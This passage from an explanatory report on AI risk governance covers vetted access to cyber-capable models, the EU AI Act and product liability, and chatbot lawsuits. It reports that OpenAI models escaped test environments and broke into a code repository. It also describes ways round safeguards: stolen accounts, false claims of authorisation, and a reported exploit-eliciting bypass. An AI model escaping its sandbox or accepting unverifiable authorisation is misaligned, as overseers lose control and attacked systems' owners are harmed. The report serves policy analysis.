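| AI defences prevent all of it | $18.25 billion | 5.5% |

Anterola and colleagues call the inputs their own illustrative estimates and make a strong claim only about unrestricted public access, for which the estimate exceeds $1 billion in every row. They find that keeping the model inside the company keeps the estimate clearly below the limit, while restricting it to vetted users may be enough, depending on how well the vetting works.

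The comparison with $1 billion is the weakest step. California's figure applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a year's total of frauds, most of them too small to be called catastrophic. As a limit on a worldwide total, $1 billion is also very strict, at only 0.2 percent of the assumed cost of cybercrime. A regulator could reasonably choose a higher figure and allow much wider access. The calculation is still useful because it makes that choice explicit, unlike the phrase "at severe scale".

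### The developers' reply

Developers answer that there is no accident data for harms that have not happened yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, describes "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged", in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote. Injury records exist for factories, rides and cars, but not for pandemics caused with the help of AI, and waiting for that data would be indefensible if the first such pandemic killed millions. Developers can at least test today whether a model would help someone cause one.

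The reply is strongest for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their formula to them but gave up on producing a number because the evidence was too thin. An attacker has to get through several stages, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. If AI doubled the chance of success in planning and changed nothing else, it would double the overall chance, but that chance could still be tiny if producing and spreading the agent remained very hard. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, and there are few agreed ways to measure how much AI helps with the later, physical stages.

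The reply is weaker for cybercrime. The FBI's internet crime centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, reporting losses of $16.6 billion, and insurers and security companies hold more data. But an added $67.9 billion, the central estimate, would raise the assumed cost of cybercrime by only about 14 percent. Researchers cannot say whether the present cost is $100 billion or $1 trillion, so they would struggle to detect such a rise, let alone attribute it to one company's model.

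A developer also does not need accident data to say how much risk it would accept. Britain's safety regulator set its limits on the risk of death by judging what people should have to put up with. A developer could publish a limit on the risk of catastrophe in the same way, before knowing whether its models meet it.

Showing that a model meets such a limit would be much harder. A precise figure based on guesses could also do harm, as AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement did at Yakima. A developer that published a risk estimate would therefore need to include its range and assumptions, as Anterola and colleagues did.

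## Vetted access: giving the full capability only to approved users

A developer can also reduce the risk from a dangerous capability by limiting who can use it. The access tier then depends on the person as well as the product. Colorado, for example, requires buyers of certain semiautomatic firearms to have an eligibility card.

AI companies have taken vetted access furthest in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. A security team looks for a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone break into a system, and may then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw, to prove the flaw is real. A criminal takes the same two steps. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason the company blocks most cyber work on its public models. The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, so the company tries to find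 out who is asking.

### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved people and organisations can use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable users may search source code for vulnerabilities. If they ask for an exploit, a *penetration test* (an attack on a system with its owner's permission) or a scan of a compiled program, the safeguards pass the request to one of the company's Opus models. Life-science research questions also go to Opus, and a separate programme gives approved biologists access to Mythos.

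Anthropic set Fable's safeguards to block more than they need to. Its *System Card* (2026) calls this a "wider safety margin" and says the company chose it because the model's cyber abilities had grown. As a result, Fable blocks some harmless work by honest users. Anthropic expects users of its coding tool to see about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that lets users search for vulnerabilities, rather than from more accurate classifiers.

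Anthropic first split a model this way in June 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did so again with version 5.2.

### What an applicant must show

Security professionals apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. The table is based on Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Its last column shows how often Claude Opus 5.5 completed a simulated multistage cyber operation in Anthropic's tests, with five attempts at each of 10 challenges. The figure in the bottom row is for the model without safeguards and comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

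| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | Anyone | Code review, patching known flaws, searching one's own source code | 0% |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | 8% |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Penetration tests and simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | 68% |
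| Specialized | A few organisations, reviewed together with the US government | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | 67.6% |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires applicants to verify their identity, describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls for their tier. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, although a Red Team review may take weeks. It may turn down organisations that it cannot verify, that do little defensive work, or that a government could force to hand over their access. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

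Approved users still face limits. Anthropic blocks some actions in real time, so Red Team members cannot, for example, deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. They also need separate approval to do security work for customers. Their own staff must then operate the model, and the customer receives only a finished product, such as a report or patched code.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

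Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Automated checks flag possible misuse for people to review. But eligible customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement for now, which leaves Anthropic with less data to investigate later. Under a system Anthropic is introducing, eligible companies will store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. This protects their privacy but is a weaker check against misuse by the companies themselves.

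Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw anyone's access, but it lists no specific grounds for doing so and describes no appeal. Anthropic can easily enforce a withdrawal because the model runs on servers that the user does not control, whereas a state that revokes a gun permit still has to recover the gun.

### OpenAI's separate cyber models

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few partner organisations. It later added tiers and gave the highest ones access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained further for security work. Members still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies and may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

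In August OpenAI divided Daybreak, its wider security project, into Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue is for defenders, and Red also covers simulated attacks. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, refuses advanced cyber requests. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), in November the company offered some Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it says beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

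Red customers therefore get a stronger model, while Anthropic's approved users get the public model with fewer blocks. OpenAI's approach has a safety advantage because someone who tricks Astra into answering still lacks GPT-6 Cyber's additional capabilities, while someone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would have everything Mythos can do. Anthropic reports finding no critical-severity way around Fable 5.1's safeguards.

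Vetting users does not prevent harm that a model causes on its own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and broke into part of a major online code repository. OpenAI later included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI also requires the model to check in with the company more often during high-risk work.

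### What the results show

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 did as well with Red Team safeguards as with none, and the safeguards interrupted none of the 50 attempts. At that tier, protection against this kind of attack depends on approving the right people, securing their accounts and noticing misuse. In terms of the hierarchy of controls, Anthropic has replaced an engineering control with administrative ones.

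According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results make it confident that it can safely share these abilities with more defenders. The results do show that the safeguards separate the lower tiers from the Red Team tier. But the benchmark measures whether a model can carry out an operation, so it cannot show whether vetting keeps criminals out or how often the Defense tier blocks the legitimate work it is supposed to allow.

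The evidence of benefit is stronger. Between April and July 2026, organisations in Project Glasswing, an earlier programme that gave them access to Mythos models, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. So far, about a quarter of the total are rated critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic considers the figures a likely undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

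These figures come from a survey of some of the partners, who classified their findings in different ways. Nobody has compared the figures with what the same teams would have found using public models, and a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone fixes it. Even so, the total is large enough that it is hard to argue the companies should have kept the models from everyone.

### A proposal for access tiers set by regulators

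Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want independent public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide who may use which models. They propose three tiers:

- *AI for Learning* covers models of deliberately limited ability, which anyone may download and use anonymously.
- *AI for Exploration* is for research and development, with registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as ability rises.
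- *Full-Scale Frontier AI* covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations may use them, for approved purposes, and developers may not publish the parameters.

A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

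A coding model's moderate ability alone would put it in tier 2, but it belongs in tier 3 if it can work for days and acquire resources without human approval. Its developer could not lower the tier by offering it as a teaching tool.

Toh and Jain also set a limit on the breadth of access, X, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously):

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The limit B falls or stays level as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and rises or stays level as demonstrated safety increases. This is a rule about what regulators should allow, so no observation could confirm it, although Toh and Jain call it the model's "prediction". They have not tested the scheme, and the curves in their paper are illustrations. To apply the formula, a regulator would need estimates like those behind Anterola and colleagues' 1.5 percent exposure limit, which were very uncertain.

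Most of the experiments that Toh and Jain cite concern open-weight models. They show that people can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so safety tests of the original are a poor guide to altered copies. In one experiment, researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's retraining service, but a developer can detect such an attack and cut off access. Nobody can do that with a downloaded copy, which is a good reason not to publish the parameters of the most dangerous models. These experiments are not evidence that three tiers work better than two, or that regulators would assign models to tiers more accurately than developers do.

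The proposal's main contribution is to separate the decision about access from capability and have someone other than the seller make it. It would also be much stricter than current practice. Fable 5.1's abilities would presumably put it in the top tier, so a customer who wanted help with a spreadsheet would need vetting. Anthropic's split release inconveniences fewer people because it restricts particular requests instead.

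### Honest researchers shut out

Individuals can apply only for Anthropic's Defense tier, so a freelance penetration tester cannot get the access that a testing firm can. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only certain US organisations could use it. Some researchers consider Daybreak Blue too restrictive, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. They say it puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

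Vetting will turn away some honest people, and because criminals are probably rare among applicants, it may reject more honest people than criminals. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them criminals, and the company catches nine of the criminals but wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else. It would turn away about 500 honest applicants and still let one criminal in. That may be worthwhile if the nine could have caused a disaster and the 500 can do most of their work with public models. It is harder to justify if the rejected applicants are researchers whose work depends on the blocked abilities.

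### Stolen and borrowed access

A criminal who fails the vetting can try to steal an approved account. If each of n accounts has a chance q of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 5 percent for 500 accounts and 39 percent for 5,000. A programme therefore gets harder to secure as it admits more defenders, even if each of them is careful. The technology site VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group reportedly accessing Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch.

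Anthropic has given Defense members until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the codes that let a program connect to the model. Until then, each key expires after seven days, which limits how long a stolen one is useful.

An approved user can also lie about having permission. A red team is allowed to attack only systems it has permission to test, but the model cannot always check whether the team has that permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. Monitoring may reveal the lie, but possibly only after the attack.

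### Who decides who is a defender?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, and that AI companies now help decide who has it. Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets, because it sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos and scans customers' code for vulnerabilities. A firm that wants to build its own scanner on Mythos for customers cannot yet apply through the programme, although Anthropic has been working with selected partners to put Mythos 5 into their products. The restriction has a plausible safety reason, since the firm's customers would not have been vetted, but Anthropic also benefits from the rule it sets.

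The best argument for Toh and Jain's proposal is that a public body would not have this conflict of interest, though it would have others. The US government already helps review applicants for the Specialized tier, and its export controls affected access to Mythos 5. When the government lifted them, Anthropic restored the model for a set of US organisations. For a bank or power company in another country, access to the best defensive tools could depend on American foreign policy.

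### When open-weight models catch up

Vetted access mostly delays attackers, because open-weight models tend to reach similar abilities some months after the best closed ones. An attacker can then use an open-weight model without an identity check or monitoring.

In one case, the capability may already have been too widely available for vetting to delay its spread. After someone reported a way to make Fable 5 find vulnerabilities and, in one instance, produce an exploit, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the failure was minor. It also described the case as borderline and said that it exposed no ability unique to Mythos, so the test does not show that open-weight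 models have caught up with Mythos.

The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose they fix half of their remaining vulnerabilities every two months. If open-weight models catch up after six months, an eighth of the vulnerabilities are left for attackers to use. If the models catch up after three, about 35 percent are left. Defenders who spend three of the six months waiting for approval are also left with about 35 percent, so slow or overly strict vetting can waste much of the time that the restriction gains.

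## The European Union: tiers by use, and duties divided between provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act sets most of its tiers by what people use a system for, while vetted access depends on who is asking. The same software can therefore be illegal in one part of a company and almost unregulated in another. The Act calls the designer the *provider* and the operator the *deployer*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who uses a chatbot at home for personal reasons therefore has no duties as a deployer, whereas Kansas gives duties to everyone who boards a ride.

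### Four tiers in one personnel department

Suppose a software company builds an assistant on a general-purpose model and sells it to an employer for its personnel department. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the assistant's risk tier depends on the task it is used for.

| What the employer uses it for | Tier | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading employees' emotions from their webcams | Prohibited | Nobody may sell or use it for this, except for medical or safety reasons |
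| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Both companies have a long list of duties |
| Answering applicants' questions in a chat window | Transparency | Applicants must learn that they are talking to a machine |
| Correcting the spelling in job adverts | The rest | No duties specific to this use |

The prohibited tier also includes social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases.

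A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. Its purpose may be on a list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Or it may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs a third-party check under EU law. (AI in factory machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery regulation.)

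A provider can keep a listed system out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts CVs by language. The provider makes that judgement itself but must record it before the system goes on sale, and a national authority can ask to see the record. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as a tool that ranks applicants by their personal qualities.

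The list takes no account of how well a system works or how many people it affects. A tool for ranking applicants is in the same tier whether it is fair or biased, and whether it handles 50 applicants or 50,000. This makes the tiers easy to apply but much cruder than the performance levels for machines, which depend on the injury, the exposure and the chance of escape.

### The tier for the largest models

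The model underneath the assistant has its own rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. A stricter tier covers models with *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need almost 800 years for that:

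10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds

With 10,000 such chips, the training would take about a month.

Developers in this tier must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply however customers use the models.

The number of operations is fairly easy to calculate but only a rough guide to what a model can do. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a developer could then match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using 3.3 × 10²⁴, and stay below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can still place such a model in the tier. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in the tier.

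### Misuse and the order of safety measures

The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The assistant's provider might intend recruiters to read every CV and treat the ranking as advice. A recruiter with 300 applications and one free afternoon will probably read only the top ten. This is misuse even though she means no harm, and the provider could easily have predicted it.

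White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the definition does not explain whether the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's intention counts. A neighbouring definition mostly resolves this by basing the intended purpose on the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. Including sales material is sensible because a company that advertises fully automatic hiring then can't call it misuse when a recruiter stops reading CVs.

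For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must then deal with them in much the same order as under ISO 12100:

1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Add mitigation and control measures for the risks that remain.
3. Give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.

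For the ranking tool, the provider could first remove names, photographs and ages from the model's input. It could then block any rejection until a recruiter has opened the CV. As a last step, it would rely on a manual to warn recruiters not to trust the ranking too much.

The first step's "technically feasible" standard doesn't mention cost, so on paper it is stricter than the British rule, which excuses safety measures whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they reduce. But the remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", and Article 9 sets no figure for this. Providers must test against predefined metrics and probability thresholds, which they largely choose themselves. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessment before sale.

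Article 9 also requires providers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect the deployer to have. A paper guillotine must have the same protection even if skilled workers use it, but a provider could argue that experienced recruiters need fewer safeguards.

### What each company has to do

The deployer's column below follows the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| | Provider (the software company) | Deployer (the employer) |
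|---|---|---|
| Before use | Reduce risks, test and document the system, write instructions | Inform affected workers and their representatives if it will use the system at the workplace |
| Data | Train and test the system on suitable data | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise and override it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
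| During use | Collect experience from customers and correct faults | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, tell applicants about the system |
| If something goes wrong | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Stop using the system if following the instructions may create a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities |

Human oversight depends on both the provider, who makes most of the decisions about the product, and the deployer, who makes most of the decisions about the people who use it. A recruiter who approves hundreds of sensible rankings may stop checking them, much as Autopilot drivers stopped watching the road. Her employer, the deployer, can give her more time per applicant, but only the provider can change a screen that makes "approve all" the easiest button to press.

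Some deployers do not seem to know that they have duties. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, a practitioner describes deployers who read the provider's obligations and conclude that compliance is "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

In July 2026 the EU also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had enough *AI literacy*, the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level. A separate rule still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

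### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on all of a provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which then remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

In the third case, a company may become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical in which Microsoft's terms forbid customers to screen job applications with its assistant, Copilot, but someone at a company does it anyway. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these rules potentially a "massive time bomb".

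Such a company would have to document and test a system that it did not build and cannot retrain. The original provider would normally have to help by supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing, and authorities will be able to fine it for refusing once the high-risk rules apply. But the provider owes no help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the customer with all the duties without much of the information needed to fulfil them.

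A fair argument for this rule is that Microsoft would not have tested Copilot for hiring, and an employer that deliberately ignores the terms has chosen the risk. The argument is much weaker when one employee pastes CVs into a chat window without telling anyone, and it is unclear whether that would make the employer a provider. The European Commission's AI Office has been drafting guidelines on how to divide responsibilities, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the regulation think tank CERRE.

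#### A stricter rule for sexual images

Two new EU bans put more of the burden on designers. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended for this. It also may not sell a system that can, without major technical changes, foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them, and the provider must respond to reported misuse.

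A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make such material. Generating it by accident does not count, even if the provider left out the necessary safeguards. Terms of use that forbid such images would hardly be enough to protect the provider, because its safeguards must reliably prevent the images. The same approach would work for hiring, where a provider that can foresee customers using its assistant to screen CVs could make it refuse.

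### Can a general-purpose model have a tier by use?

The main criticism of tiers by use is that a general-purpose model has no single use. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) argues that the idea of an intended purpose, which comes from product safety law, therefore fits systems such as ChatGPT and Copilot badly. A provider can avoid the high-risk tier by describing its product vaguely or excluding risky purposes, while customers still use it for those purposes.

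One reply, suggested by the Act's structure, is that much of the harm depends on how a model is used, since the same model can correct a job advert or unfairly reject a thousand applicants. Putting the model in the high-risk tier would burden every harmless use. The Act instead puts the duties on whoever gives the model a high-risk purpose, and has a separate tier for dangers that come from the model's abilities, such as help with cyberattacks.

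I find this reply convincing where a company deliberately builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, because that company knows the use and can test for it. It is less convincing for improvised uses, where nobody may realise that the duties have moved. The separate tier does not solve this problem, because it addresses only large-scale risks from the most advanced models.

Retraining a model can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a new provider only if the retraining uses more than roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most retraining uses less. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must keep the modified model compliant in those cases.

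### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* gives the original dates for these rules.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
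| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators of synthetic content already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Bans on sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

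The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and guidance were available, but the legislators chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, though the standards could be late again.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that has sold one unit by then can keep selling the same model, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The ride standard also exempts older designs, but unlike the AI Act, it requires them to have a record of safe public use. A provider could release its ranking tool in November 2027 and then avoid major changes, even ones that would improve safety, to keep the exemption.

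Authorities can already enforce the first prohibitions and the transparency duties. In its *AI Act update* (2026), FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, urged members to check whether they were affected. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. But nobody can yet measure whether the high-risk rules reduce harm.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The Office can impose daily penalties on a company that does not cooperate, up to 5 percent of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. For a company with €36.5 billion in yearly turnover, that could be €5 million a day. National authorities would supervise the hiring assistant, because a different company developed its model.

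### The new liability directive

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but the fines do not go to victims. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction moved the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A substantial update after the corrected date may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

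The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product even if it runs on a remote server, so online chatbots are covered. Its introduction excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's harmful answer is information or the output of a defective product. Manufacturers remain responsible after the sale because a product stays within their control for as long as they can supply updates.

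The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability under it. An applicant whom the ranking tool unfairly rejects would have to rely on other laws, even though the risk of unfair rejection is one of the main reasons hiring tools are in the high-risk tier.

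#### What the victim has to prove

Victims normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult when the manufacturer has all the data. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes new access to evidence and new presumptions that the manufacturer can try to rebut.

Suppose a car with driver-assistance software hits a pedestrian and she sues the manufacturer. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence such as the car's logs. The court presumes that the car was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the car breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, she may have to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

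The delay to the high-risk rules could weaken this protection. Once those rules apply, an injured person may be able to use a violation of them to help prove a defect, but until then she has to prove it on another basis.

Only the victim's own fault can reduce the compensation or rule it out. Say a worker suffers €50,000 in damage from a defective robot and is 20 percent at fault, while his employer is 50 percent at fault and the manufacturer 30 percent. If the court reduces the award by his share, the manufacturer owes him €40,000, not €15,000, and he doesn't have to work out which company was more at fault. The manufacturer can then try to recover some of that money from the employer under national law.

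#### Free and open-source software

The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software does not apply when someone supplies the software for a price or, in most cases, for personal data. If a manufacturer builds free software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the software's original developer, is liable for defects in that software. A company that builds a product on a free open-weight model may therefore be liable for harm caused by the model's defects. The model's developer could also be liable if it released the model as part of its business.

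The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems is narrower. It does not cover systems that are high-risk or subject to the prohibitions or transparency duties (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

#### Progress in the member states

The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption at the start of the year. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith listed some states as finished and was still tracking others, so the new rules may start late in parts of the EU.

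The directive generally forbids states to give victims more or less protection than it does, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that national drafts already differ. They differ, for example, on the *development risk defence*, which frees a manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers are likely to use this defence, because even experts often cannot predict how a model will fail. The manufacturer pays for such failures in states that remove the defence, but elsewhere the victim may have to bear the loss.

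## Chatbot lawsuits: the defence that the user misused the product

Since 2024, American courts have been considering whether product liability law covers chatbots, mostly in lawsuits from families who say a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. The companies argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech rather than a product, and OpenAI also blames the user for misusing it. Accounts of the conversations come mainly from the families' complaints, which a judge must take as true when deciding whether a case can proceed.

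### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. According to his mother's complaint, he talked mostly to chatbots playing *Game of Thrones* characters, some of which gave romantic and sexual replies. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and suspected that social media was the cause. He died by suicide in February 2024.

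His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had built chatbots at Google before they left, and Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Judge Anne Conway set out the allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Many of them concern how the app worked:

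- It did not confirm users' ages, and until August 2024 it was rated suitable for children of 12.
- Users had no way to report indecent content or exclude it.
- The characters imitated people. They stuttered, showed the moving dots of someone typing, and often insisted that they were real.
- Some characters presented themselves as therapists or psychologists.

Garcia's claims included strict liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. In May 2025 Judge Conway dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the conduct had been directed at her son.

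The companies argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Judge Conway agreed that they did not have the kind of control over Sewell that a hospital has over a patient. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. The complaint alleged that the companies had known of the risks for years, and that allegation was enough at this stage of the case.

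The companies also said Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's use of technology or usually read warnings. Judge Conway knew of no rule requiring a parent to show this at the outset. Such evidence could have mattered at trial, because in Florida a person who ignores a warning label can't sue over what the label left out.

#### Did the judge decide that the app is a product?

Legal commentators differ on whether a chatbot is a product. Mealey's *Judge* (2025), a news report, reports that a chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its outputs are not protected speech. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* takes a middle position, treating the app as a product only where the alleged defect lies in its design.

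Winston & Strawn's reading matches the order. Judge Conway wrote that the app counts as a product "so far as" Garcia is suing over faults in the app itself, and not over the ideas its characters express. She therefore decided the question for only part of the case, and she did not specify which claims belong to that part. Garcia's lawyers, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), described the core issue as whether the underlying language model is a defective product, but the judge's conclusion was about the app.

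Mealey's also misstates the ruling on speech. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbot's output is speech, so the companies can still try to prove that it is.

Her distinction comes from older cases in which courts treated the container as a product but not the ideas inside it. A Florida court had applied it to Lyft, whose app allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The court treated the app as a product because the claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed. A missing age check is easy to treat the same way.

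Romantic or suicidal conversations are harder cases. Judge Conway reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That can't be the whole test, because everything a chatbot says depends on how it was designed. A narrower test would be whether the company could make the change the family wants without deciding which ideas the chatbot may express. Adding an age check or removing the typing dots would pass this test, but forbidding the chatbot to discuss a subject would fail it.

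#### The mushroom guide

Companies that argue product liability law doesn't cover words can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 federal appeals court decision. Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the publisher. The court ruled against them, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check the author's facts. It worried that strict liability would make people afraid to publish.

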